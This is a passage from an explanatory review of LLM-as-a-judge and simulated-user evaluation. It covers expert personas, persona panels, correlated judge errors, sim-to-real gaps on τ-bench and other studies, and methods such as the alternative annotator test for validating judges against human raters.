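An expert persona might be more promising, since members of a profession share standards. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested one persona in dietetics and one in clinical psychology. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, first with no persona and then as an expert. The researchers later recruited ten lay users per field.

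| Whose overall preference | Agreement with GPT-4, no persona | Agreement with GPT-4 as an expert | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% | 72% |
| Lay users, dietetics | 80% | 76% | — |
| Lay users, mental health | 80% | 76% | — |

The study's best-known results, 68% and 64%, are therefore the ones with the expert persona. The persona moved GPT-4's verdicts only slightly closer to those of experts and further from those of lay users, though this was the right direction. Each field had 25 questions, so a difference of four percentage points amounts to one question.

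On narrower questions, personas had mixed effects. In dietetics, agreement on accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, but agreement on personalisation fell from 56% to 44%. In mental health, agreement on clarity fell from 70% to 40%. Each category had only about ten questions, so even that drop may reflect about three changed verdicts.

The written explanations suggest why a job title wasn't enough. GPT-4 often treated a more detailed answer as a clearer one, whereas psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a client. One psychologist preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might worry unnecessarily about the extra details. GPT-4 also missed harmful advice that the experts noticed. A rubric that named these problems might have helped more than "act as a clinical psychologist".

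Other role instructions mainly change how strict a judge is. In *SLMJury* (2026), a lenient persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on questions with known answers from 86.8% to 76.6%, but changed Qwen3-14B's by only 0.1 points. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts in strictness when six models judged search results. One persona, a nightclub interior designer, judged documents about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing. Most verdicts stayed close to those given without a persona, and the larger models still ranked the search systems in much the same order.

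Matching one group of people can also mean failing to match another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one judge's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowdworkers' ratings. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on the article being summarized. A developer therefore has to decide whose ratings the judge should match before choosing a persona.

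### Five personas judging an interface

In a persona panel, several judges with different personas score the same thing and a program combines their scores. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built one to evaluate app and web interfaces. Fourteen models each created interfaces for 500 requests, and five people rated each of the 7,000 screenshots on qualities such as usability, trust and control.

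For each request, the researchers chose five personas from a pool of 1,000 invented users. The five included at least one similar pair and one very different pair. Each persona had personality traits, a level of technical skill and answers to questions about interfaces. For example, a user who dislikes losing control might have answered that she always looks for an undo button.

The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, played all five personas. Each persona rated the screenshot separately, then saw the others' ratings and reasons. The prompt allowed a persona to change its score if another raised something relevant to its concerns, and made agreeable or anxious personas easier to persuade. The final score was a weighted average that gave more weight to personas with expertise and familiarity with the kind of interface, but no persona could have more than twice another's weight.

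| Method | Correlation with people's average | Average error on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas without their recorded answers | 0.811 | 0.196 |
| Five personas with their recorded answers | 0.891 | 0.121 |
| The same panel with discussion and weighting | 0.922 | 0.110 |

These improvements are large, and a change in leniency alone would not have raised the correlation. Averaging several prompts helped, but personas with recorded answers helped much more. Personas with only traits added just 0.02 to the correlation from averaging five prompts.

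The recorded answers may have helped by giving the judge more specific things to look for, whether or not they represented different users. Giving the same answers to a judge without personas would test this. The invented users are another possible source of error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the usual ways of generating personas with language models systematically bias simulations.

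### The right average with the wrong spread

Wu and colleagues scored their panel against the average of five people, which doesn't show whether it reproduced their disagreements. In a hypothetical example, ten students and ten personas rate Coach Ray's reply to Ana:

| Raters | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Scores of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 4 of 10 |
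| Persona panel | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1 of 10 |

The panel predicts the students' average rating exactly. But its ratings suggest that nearly everyone finds Coach Ray acceptable, when three students love him and three can't stand him. A developer who saw only the panel's ratings might leave him as he is and miss a reason to let users choose a gentler coach.

The interface panel's scores had little spread even before discussion. The standard deviation among its five members averaged 0.283 on each quality. If four members give a screenshot a 4 and the fifth gives it a 3, the standard deviation is 0.4. Discussion reduced the average to 0.134 and left 43% of the panels in complete agreement.

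Wu and colleagues also divided the personas into groups and found that those with high and low technical skill disagreed most about control. They describe this as real disagreement between user groups, but the users were simulated, so the result could instead come from a stereotype about people who are bad with computers. Comparing real users with high and low technical skill would show which explanation is right.

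A judge can misrepresent human opinion even when its scores correlate strongly with people's. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests advice on executive decisions, DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with each other. But it rated the best models too high and the worst too low, and its scores did not reflect the diversity of human opinion.

Agreement among personas is also weak evidence that people would agree. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had judges with personas compare answers to prompts tailored to particular users. On a small set of cases chosen because the judges agreed, people agreed with each other only 40% of the time and with the judges 50% of the time. On the original, untailored prompts, people and judges agreed 89.5% of the time.

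### Shared errors

Averaging scores across personas cancels errors only if the personas make different mistakes. Suppose people would give Coach Ray's reply a 2 for empathy because it is dismissive, but the underlying model fails to detect this. Five personas might score the reply 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, which averages to 4. Adding a hundred more personas that also miss the dismissiveness would not bring the average closer to 2.

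A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If five personas' errors correlate at 0.8, their votes are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent votes. Adding more personas with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

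Using a panel of different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. It agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

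Adding more judges would also do little to reproduce the spread of human opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 matched the distribution of people's answers only about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human raters would. These panels used different models without personas, and their tasks had little to do with social behaviour. Personas on a single model might share even more errors than different models do, since the same model produces every score.

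This is consistent with the interface result, because asking one model to consider an undo button, a confusing menu and a missing explanation can improve its average score without producing five independent opinions. A panel is therefore most useful when a developer wants an average and can check it against human ratings. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds in that check by treating persona ratings as biased substitutes for human ratings and combining the two.

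## Do simulated users rate an assistant as real users do?

A judge with a persona usually reads a finished conversation, but a simulated user also takes part in it, so its mistakes can change both the assistant's behavior and the score the assistant receives. In customer-service tests, most simulated users made the assistant's job easier than people did, and GPT-5.1 rated the service more generously than the people who had used it. Describing a real user to the simulator has improved agreement with people, mainly on averages. Real users' ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they partly reflect what people expected beforehand.

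### Two jobs

Suppose the real Ana and a simulated Ana each talk to Coach Ray and then rate him. The real Ana says only that she is thinking of dropping out. Coach Ray misjudges what she wants, and she gives him a 2. The simulated Ana explains in her first message that she failed an exam and wants sympathy, not homework. Coach Ray responds well, and she gives him a 5.

That 5 may be a fair rating of the second conversation, but it is a poor estimate of Ana's rating, because she would never have written that first message. Improving how the simulator rates conversations wouldn't correct this error. Researchers can find out how much of a disagreement comes from the rating alone by having a model rate real users' conversations.

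### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested both jobs on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. In one task, a customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. An AI agent looks up records and makes changes while following company policy, and a program then checks whether the database is in the expected state.

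The researchers recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a crowdwork site, to play the customers. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Each of 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Afterwards, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about the agent, including whether it had completed the task, whether it seemed human and whether they would use it again.

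GPT-5 screened out participants who seemed careless. In a trial on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject people who behaved unusually, the remaining participants were more uniform than real customers.

The simulators gave the agent more help than people did. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order he meant, he wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added, without being asked, that the customer didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

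The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". The agent did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people, but the researchers think this is because those models struggled to follow the task instructions.

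### Who thought the agent seemed human?

Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1's ratings because it agreed with people about as much as the average simulator did. The table shows how far its average answer was from the participants' average. The last column shows each gap divided by the distance between the lowest and highest answers.

| Question | Possible answers | GPT-5.1 minus people | Share of the scale |
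|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent seem human? | 3 | +1.11 | 55% |
| Would you use it again? | 5 | +0.83 | 21% |
| Did it complete the task? | 5 | −0.15 | 4% |

The possible answers to the first question were no, partially and yes, and GPT-5.1's ratings were more than a full step above people's. GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about task success, but that gap is hard to interpret because one of the five possible answers was that company policy had prevented the task, which has no clear place between failure and success.

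As in SOTOPIA, the model rated hard-to-define qualities too highly. GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same interactions, so easier conversations can't explain the difference. But the participants had been in the conversations, while GPT-5.1 assessed them as an outside observer. The participants had also seen some of the agent's intermediate steps on screen, and some complained that these made the agent wordy. People who only read the transcripts might also have given higher ratings than the participants. Having such readers answer the same survey would show how much of the gap comes from using a model and how much from using an observer.

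Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. The program can reject a solution that would have satisfied the customer, or accept one that wouldn't. But customers can also be wrong, since they can't check whether the agent changed the right order in the database.

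### The User-Sim Index

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues combined six scores, each out of 100, into one average:

User-Sim Index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely a simulator matches people in communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. Each combines several habits, which programs count mainly by looking for particular words and patterns. A habit's score is twice the smaller of the simulator's and people's rates, divided by the sum of the two rates and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o therefore scores 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) × 100, or about 48, for politeness and about 7 for very short messages.

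Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. It is the average gap across five levels of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. Eval is 100 × (1 − the average rating error), with all survey answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Score | People compared with each other | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3 Haiku |
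|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 22.1 |
| Information sharing | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 55.7 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 56.9 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 61.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, at 76.0. But Claude 3 Haiku, which had one of the lower indexes, came closest to people's ratings. Ratings make up only a sixth of the index, so a developer who needs a simulator to rate assistants should look at the rating score separately.

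The human score of 97.4 for ratings seems too high. It implies that people's answers differed by an average of 2.6% of the scale, but neighbouring answers to a five-option question are 25% apart. So two people who had separate conversations with the agent would have to give the same answer about nine times in ten. Perhaps the human figure compares group averages, while the models' figures compare individual tasks. If the true human score were 75, people's index would fall to about 89, still well above 76.

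More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's Chatbot Arena rating and found a consistent relationship only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, lower than Claude 3 Haiku.

Newer models still don't behave like the full range of real users. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing conversations from WildChat. They had a model describe how each user made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant, then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On their measure, where 0 means identical behaviour, two sets of real users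 differed by 0.03 on coding and 0.02 on writing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose simulators, differed from real users by about 0.25 on coding and 0.47 on writing. A mix of two simulators that behaved differently was closer to real users than either simulator alone.

The two studies rank some simulators very differently. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, came last on τ-bench with an index of 46.9, but tied with the best models on coding. The studies used different measures, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a developer can't assume that a simulator validated on one task will suit another.

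### An attempt to fix the simulator

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the problems with a new prompt, in which they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional language became rarer. The gap in task outcomes widened, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This one small test doesn't rule out a better prompt, but it shows that correcting one habit can make others worse.

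The researchers acknowledge that their participants were playing a role. Someone who has really lost a refund might be angrier than a participant, or more patient because the money matters. All the participants lived in the US, and each task had only three human conversations.

They also tested only one agent, GPT-5.2, with people. They later switched the agent to Gemini 3.1 Pro without collecting new human conversations or new ratings, and five simulators kept largely the same order. Their conclusions about ratings therefore apply to GPT-5.2 as a customer-service agent, and a companion app such as Coach Ray would need its own comparison.

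### Which users does a simulator resemble?

A simulator can match the average person and still misrepresent particular groups. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete retail tasks from τ-bench with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were White people who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black people who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Most combinations of age group and dialect or country had about 40 people, and each person did four of the 18 tasks used.

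The researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, then chose three tasks at each of six levels, from zero successes to five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design. The calibration error below is the average gap between simulated and real success rates across those levels.

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
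| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

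Nobody knows what caused the gap between the American groups. Their messages were similar in length, politeness and how often they contained questions. Race and dialect also overlapped in this sample, so the study can't separate their effects.

Part of the calibration error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If an agent has a 15% chance of completing a task, it will fail five times in a row 44% of the time, and the task would then count as one it never completes. The agent would complete some of these tasks on another attempt, even with the same simulator. This could help explain why people in the US sample succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks in this category, but not why one American group did so much worse than the other.

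A developer who relied on simulated conversations might also fix the wrong faults. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones to the agent alone. Human users caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations by misunderstanding, being ambiguous or leaving things out. A good agent may have to prevent such failures, and a simulator that follows instructions precisely gives it few chances to do so.

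Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Limiting its politeness reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, while a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points. The study measured success rather than satisfaction, but ratings from simulated conversations would miss any dissatisfaction caused by failures that only real users encounter.

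### Copying a real user's habits

A more detailed description of the user can make simulated conversations more realistic. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. The crowdworkers chose a maths problem or a document to write, worked on it with the assistant, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users and, with a separate prompt, rated the simulated conversations.

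The researchers had GPT-4o read each real conversation and write a profile of the user's knowledge or preferences, writing habits and way of interacting. Without a profile, the simulated maths students wrote an average of 89.5 words per message, compared with 15.5 for people. For tutoring, the best profile included only the way of interacting, such as how often the student asked for clarification, and it cut the average to 23.5 words. For documents, the full profile worked best.

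The table shows rank correlations between GPT-4o's ratings of the simulated conversations and people's ratings of the real ones. The middle row uses average ratings for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or for each of three document types.

| Level of comparison | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, best profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
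| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The researchers emphasise the middle row, which shows the largest improvement. Agreement on single conversations stayed low. The simulator didn't need a profile to rank the nine maths tutors. Its poor ranking of the nine writing assistants is less worrying than it looks, because people's average ratings for seven of them were within 0.4 points of each other.

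When the same GPT-4o rater read the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's ratings across the 27 groups at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. For documents, most of the lost agreement therefore came from replacing the real conversations with simulated ones. For tutoring, doing so lowered the correlation only from 0.83 to 0.77 once the simulator had a profile. Some of the loss was not due to the simulator, because real users' experiences also differ. When two people used the same assistant for the same topic or problem, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of pairs writing documents and 55.9% of pairs solving maths problems.

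The profiles may also have made the test too easy. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the conversation whose rating it had to match, and the profile included the user's confidence and emotional expression. If a bad tutor had frustrated a student, the profile could describe a frustrated student, and the simulated conversation would then go badly too. Profiles written from a person's other conversations would avoid this. They would also give a fairer test of whether simulated users can help developers, who need ratings of a new assistant before anyone has used it.

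Dou and colleagues found that adding a limit on message length to the profiles made the simulated users' messages most like real users' messages. But greater similarity did not consistently improve agreement between simulated and real users' ratings of the assistants.

### Judges that join the conversation

Some evaluations score an assistant by the simulated user's emotions during the conversation. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a model plays someone seeking emotional support, with a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After each of the assistant's replies, the model reasons about how that person would feel, updates a numerical emotion score and uses the score to generate the next message. The final emotion score is the assistant's result.

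A simulated Ana might ask for advice while secretly wanting someone to listen. If Coach Ray asks which chapter she will open, her emotion score could fall, and her next message would be colder. This tests whether he notices and changes his approach, which a judge can't test with a fixed transcript. However, one mistaken emotional reaction from the simulated Ana can affect the rest of the conversation.

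The paper's first version reports that emotion scores correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the dialogue. DeepSeek-V3 produced both sets of ratings, with no human raters. It also played the person seeking support, and it based its questionnaire ratings on that character's inner thoughts. The correlations therefore show that DeepSeek-V3 was fairly consistent with itself, but not that a real person would have felt better.

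Changing the model that played the user changed the scores. The average over all assistants was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o, though the assistants' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.91). In spot checks, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o rewarded generic reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 was stricter. A real user could react either way, so we can't choose between the two models without human ratings.

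Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, provide some human evidence. They placed a judge inside a life-simulation game, as a member of a five-person family, to create situations that might not arise otherwise. To test whether a character kept promises, for example, the judge asked for a coffee and watched whether the character fetched one. The researchers compared it with two judges that could only read records of ordinary play, one of which could search them. All three used GPT-5.4-mini and could answer pass, fail or insufficient evidence on 32 criteria.

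| Judge | Gave a pass or fail | Matched human label | Passes found | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the record | 56% | 33% | 64% | 8% |
| Searches the record | 54% | 40% | 51% | 32% |
| Joins the game | 92% | 70% | 82% | 60% |

The human labels included 114 passes and 144 failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have matched 56% of them, more than either judge that relied on records. Those two scored badly largely because an answer of "insufficient evidence" counted as wrong. When the searching judge gave a verdict, it matched the human label about three quarters of the time, roughly as often as the judge that joined the game. The main advantage of joining the game was that the judge could find evidence, especially about conflict, where it matched 96% of the labels, compared with 33% on memory.

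It still missed 40% of the failures. A participating judge can also give away the answer, for instance by reminding a character of a promise while testing whether the character remembers it. Ryu and colleagues added a check that rejects such leading questions. Their human labels are third-person judgements of game characters' behaviour, so the labels support using the judge to find faults, but not to predict how much a player would enjoy a character's company.

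### What users' own ratings measure

People's ratings of an assistant depend partly on what they hear about it beforehand, which complicates using those ratings as the standard for simulated users. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate a picture, write a job-related message and invent funny acronyms. Before starting, participants saw a page describing a model. The description was accurate for a third of them, while the others read about a stronger or weaker model than the one they would use.

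Before using the model, people who had read a description of a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read a description of a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks, but the researchers report that it did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people had actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it.

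The researchers also asked what predicted changes in people's opinions, measured on one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. The figures below show the expected change in opinion, in standard deviations, when each factor rises by one standard deviation.

| Factor | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
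| Gain in confidence working with the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Neither figure for quality was statistically significant, but the quality scores were noisy enough to hide a modest effect. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with human raters' scores at only about 0.30, about the same as human raters' scores correlated with each other. Asking whether a model met expectations is also close to asking whether someone's opinion of it improved, so we would expect the answers to be strongly related. The randomly assigned descriptions are better evidence, because the groups had the same mix of tasks but formed different opinions.

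Suppose one app advertises Coach Ray as the world's best study coach and another presents him as an early experiment. Ana might rate him differently in the two apps even if he said the same things in both. A simulation of Ana that wasn't given either description couldn't reproduce that difference, so a mismatch between its rating and hers wouldn't prove that it had misinterpreted the conversation.

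Users' ratings are still the right standard for customer satisfaction, since expectations are part of satisfaction. They are less suitable for deciding which of two assistants is better if users have heard different things about each. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the assistants' identities or measuring and accounting for people's expectations. They also argue that expectations affect Chatbot Arena's rankings. The effect should be weaker there than in their experiment because the models are anonymous, though some voters may recognise a model from its style.

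## How can a judge be tested and corrected before it replaces raters?

To test a judge, a developer can have at least three people rate each of about 100 conversations, then check whether the judge agrees with them as well as another person would. A judge that fails may still be useful for ranking very different systems or for making a small set of human ratings more precise. All of these uses require new human ratings, because a judge that works on one task often fails on another.

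### Collecting the right ratings

The developer first has to decide whose opinion the judge should match. For Coach Ray, that could be the students who use him, trained counsellors or ordinary readers. The test conversations should come from the same systems and users as the conversations the judge will score later.

A judge's agreement with people on someone else's data is a poor substitute for testing it on your own, because agreement varies widely between tasks. In JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets from Bavaresco and colleagues, GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.66 on whether a reply plausibly belonged to a telephone conversation. On Persona Chat, a dataset of small talk, the average correlation across four qualities was 0.22. The human ceilings were 0.80 and 0.61, so task difficulty explains only part of the difference. On one set of safety judgments about chatbots,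 GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, which means it agreed with people less often than expected by chance.

No single model was the best judge of everything. Mixtral-8x22B beat GPT-4o on summaries (0.54 versus 0.35) but lost to it on recipes (0.60 versus 0.78). All the models agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on text from other models. The two kinds of text came from different datasets, so the tasks may explain some of this gap. Even so, testing a judge on human conversations and then using it on a chatbot is risky.

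Each conversation needs ratings from several people because a single rating doesn't show how much people disagree. The developer should store each rating, not only the average. As with personas, the developer should choose the judge's prompt using one set of conversations and test it on another.

### Leaving out one rater at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose three counsellors rate Coach Ray's empathy in one conversation as 2, 3 and 5, and the judge rates it 3. The test leaves out each counsellor in turn and checks whether the judge's rating or that counsellor's is closer to the other two.

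On a graded scale, the root-mean-square error measures closeness. It is the square root of the average squared difference. The counsellor who gave a 2 differs from the others by 1 and 3, so the error is √((1 + 9) / 2), or about 2.24.

| Missing counsellor's score | Other two scores | Counsellor's error | Judge's error | Who is closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 and 5 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Judge |
| 3 | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Tie |
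| 5 | 2 and 3 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Judge |

For labels such as "dismissive" and "not dismissive", the test uses the share of the other raters who chose the same label.

The developer repeats this for every conversation and calculates two percentages for each counsellor. The first is how often the judge was at least as close to the others as the counsellor was, and the second is how often the counsellor was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both, so if the judge is closer in 33 of 100 conversations, the counsellor in 33, and they tie in 34, both percentages are 67%.

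Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues then let it be slightly worse. They subtract 20 percentage points from the human figure if the raters are experts, 15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 10 if they are crowdworkers. The judge beats a rater if its percentage is significantly higher than this reduced figure. It passes the overall test if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

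The size of the allowance can decide the result. In the example, the judge and the counsellor do equally well, but with 100 conversations the difference between them has a margin of error of about 16 points. The judge therefore beats the counsellor with a 20-point allowance (p = 0.008) but not with a 10-point one (p = 0.11). When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance for four models, almost none passed on any dataset with an allowance below 5 points, and almost all passed with one above 30. A developer should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

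The recommended 20-point allowance for experts is generous. With enough conversations, a judge could pass even if every expert beat it by 19 points at matching the other experts. That may be acceptable when experts are scarce, but not when the developer hired them because mistakes would be dangerous. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different allowance.

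### Passing on some qualities and failing on others

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One dataset was MT-Bench, the source of the 2023 claim that model judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other. No model beat even one rater on it when the prompt had no worked examples. MT-Bench had only about two ratings per conversation, so the models may have failed partly for lack of evidence.

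The dataset closest to Coach Ray's work contains expert ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four experts and passed overall, but results varied widely across the ten qualities the experts had rated. All six models passed on sensitivity, and none passed on four of the other qualities. Calderon and colleagues write that the models often failed on qualities that required more emotional intelligence or better understanding of context. A developer should run the test separately for each quality, because a model can pass overall and still fail on the qualities that matter most.

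Lopsided ratings can also let a bad judge pass. In a set of news summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B was the only model that gave it about as often and the only one that did well on this quality, yet its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight. A test of rudeness could have the same problem if few replies are rude, so a developer should check that the judge finds those replies.

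The test also needs a change for first-person ratings, because only Ana can report how she felt about her conversation. Calderon and colleagues describe a version in which one expert provides the standard, and the developer tests whether the judge or other recruited raters come closer to the expert's ratings. The developer could treat Ana as the expert on her own experience and compare the judge with outsiders who read her transcript. But if the outsiders guess poorly, the judge can beat them and still be wrong about Ana most of the time.

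### When different people rate different conversations

The original test requires the same people to rate the same conversations, but crowdworkers often rate a few and leave. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a version that doesn't require a record of who gave which rating. It draws a random sample of conversations and three human ratings for each, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating. It repeats this many times and compares Krippendorff's alpha with and without the judge.

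By default, the judge is allowed to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04 when the judge replaces one of them. The judge passes if at least 95% of the random samples stay within their limits.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 35.3% of 201 model-dataset combinations when they reasoned before answering. The figure rose to 47.3% with the best of up to five prompts for each combination, but this is somewhat too favourable because the researchers used the test results to choose the prompts.

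As in JUDGE-BENCH, the task mattered more than the model. All 11 text judges passed the test for restaurant-review sentiment, but none passed it for the persuasion or loneliness datasets. On the loneliness dataset, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 when the best judge replaced one of them.

There is some evidence that the test passes the right judges. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. No such labels exist for empathy, and the test can't detect mistakes that people and the judge share.

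A pass means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people (alpha) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of people's preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. In such cases, a developer would do better to clarify the question or choose different raters before testing a judge.

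An average over all raters can also hide a failure with one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues combined everyone's ratings. When they required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B succeeded, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Even a good judge with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all 13 only 25% of the time. But three models failing in the same group is reason enough to collect more ratings from it.

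### Easy and contested conversations

A judge can have a respectable overall score even if it does badly on the cases people disagree on. He and colleagues show this in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* with the 400 programmers' notes, which six people scored separately on what had changed and why. The table shows the alpha between GPT-4 and the median human score, next to the alpha between each person and the median of the other five.

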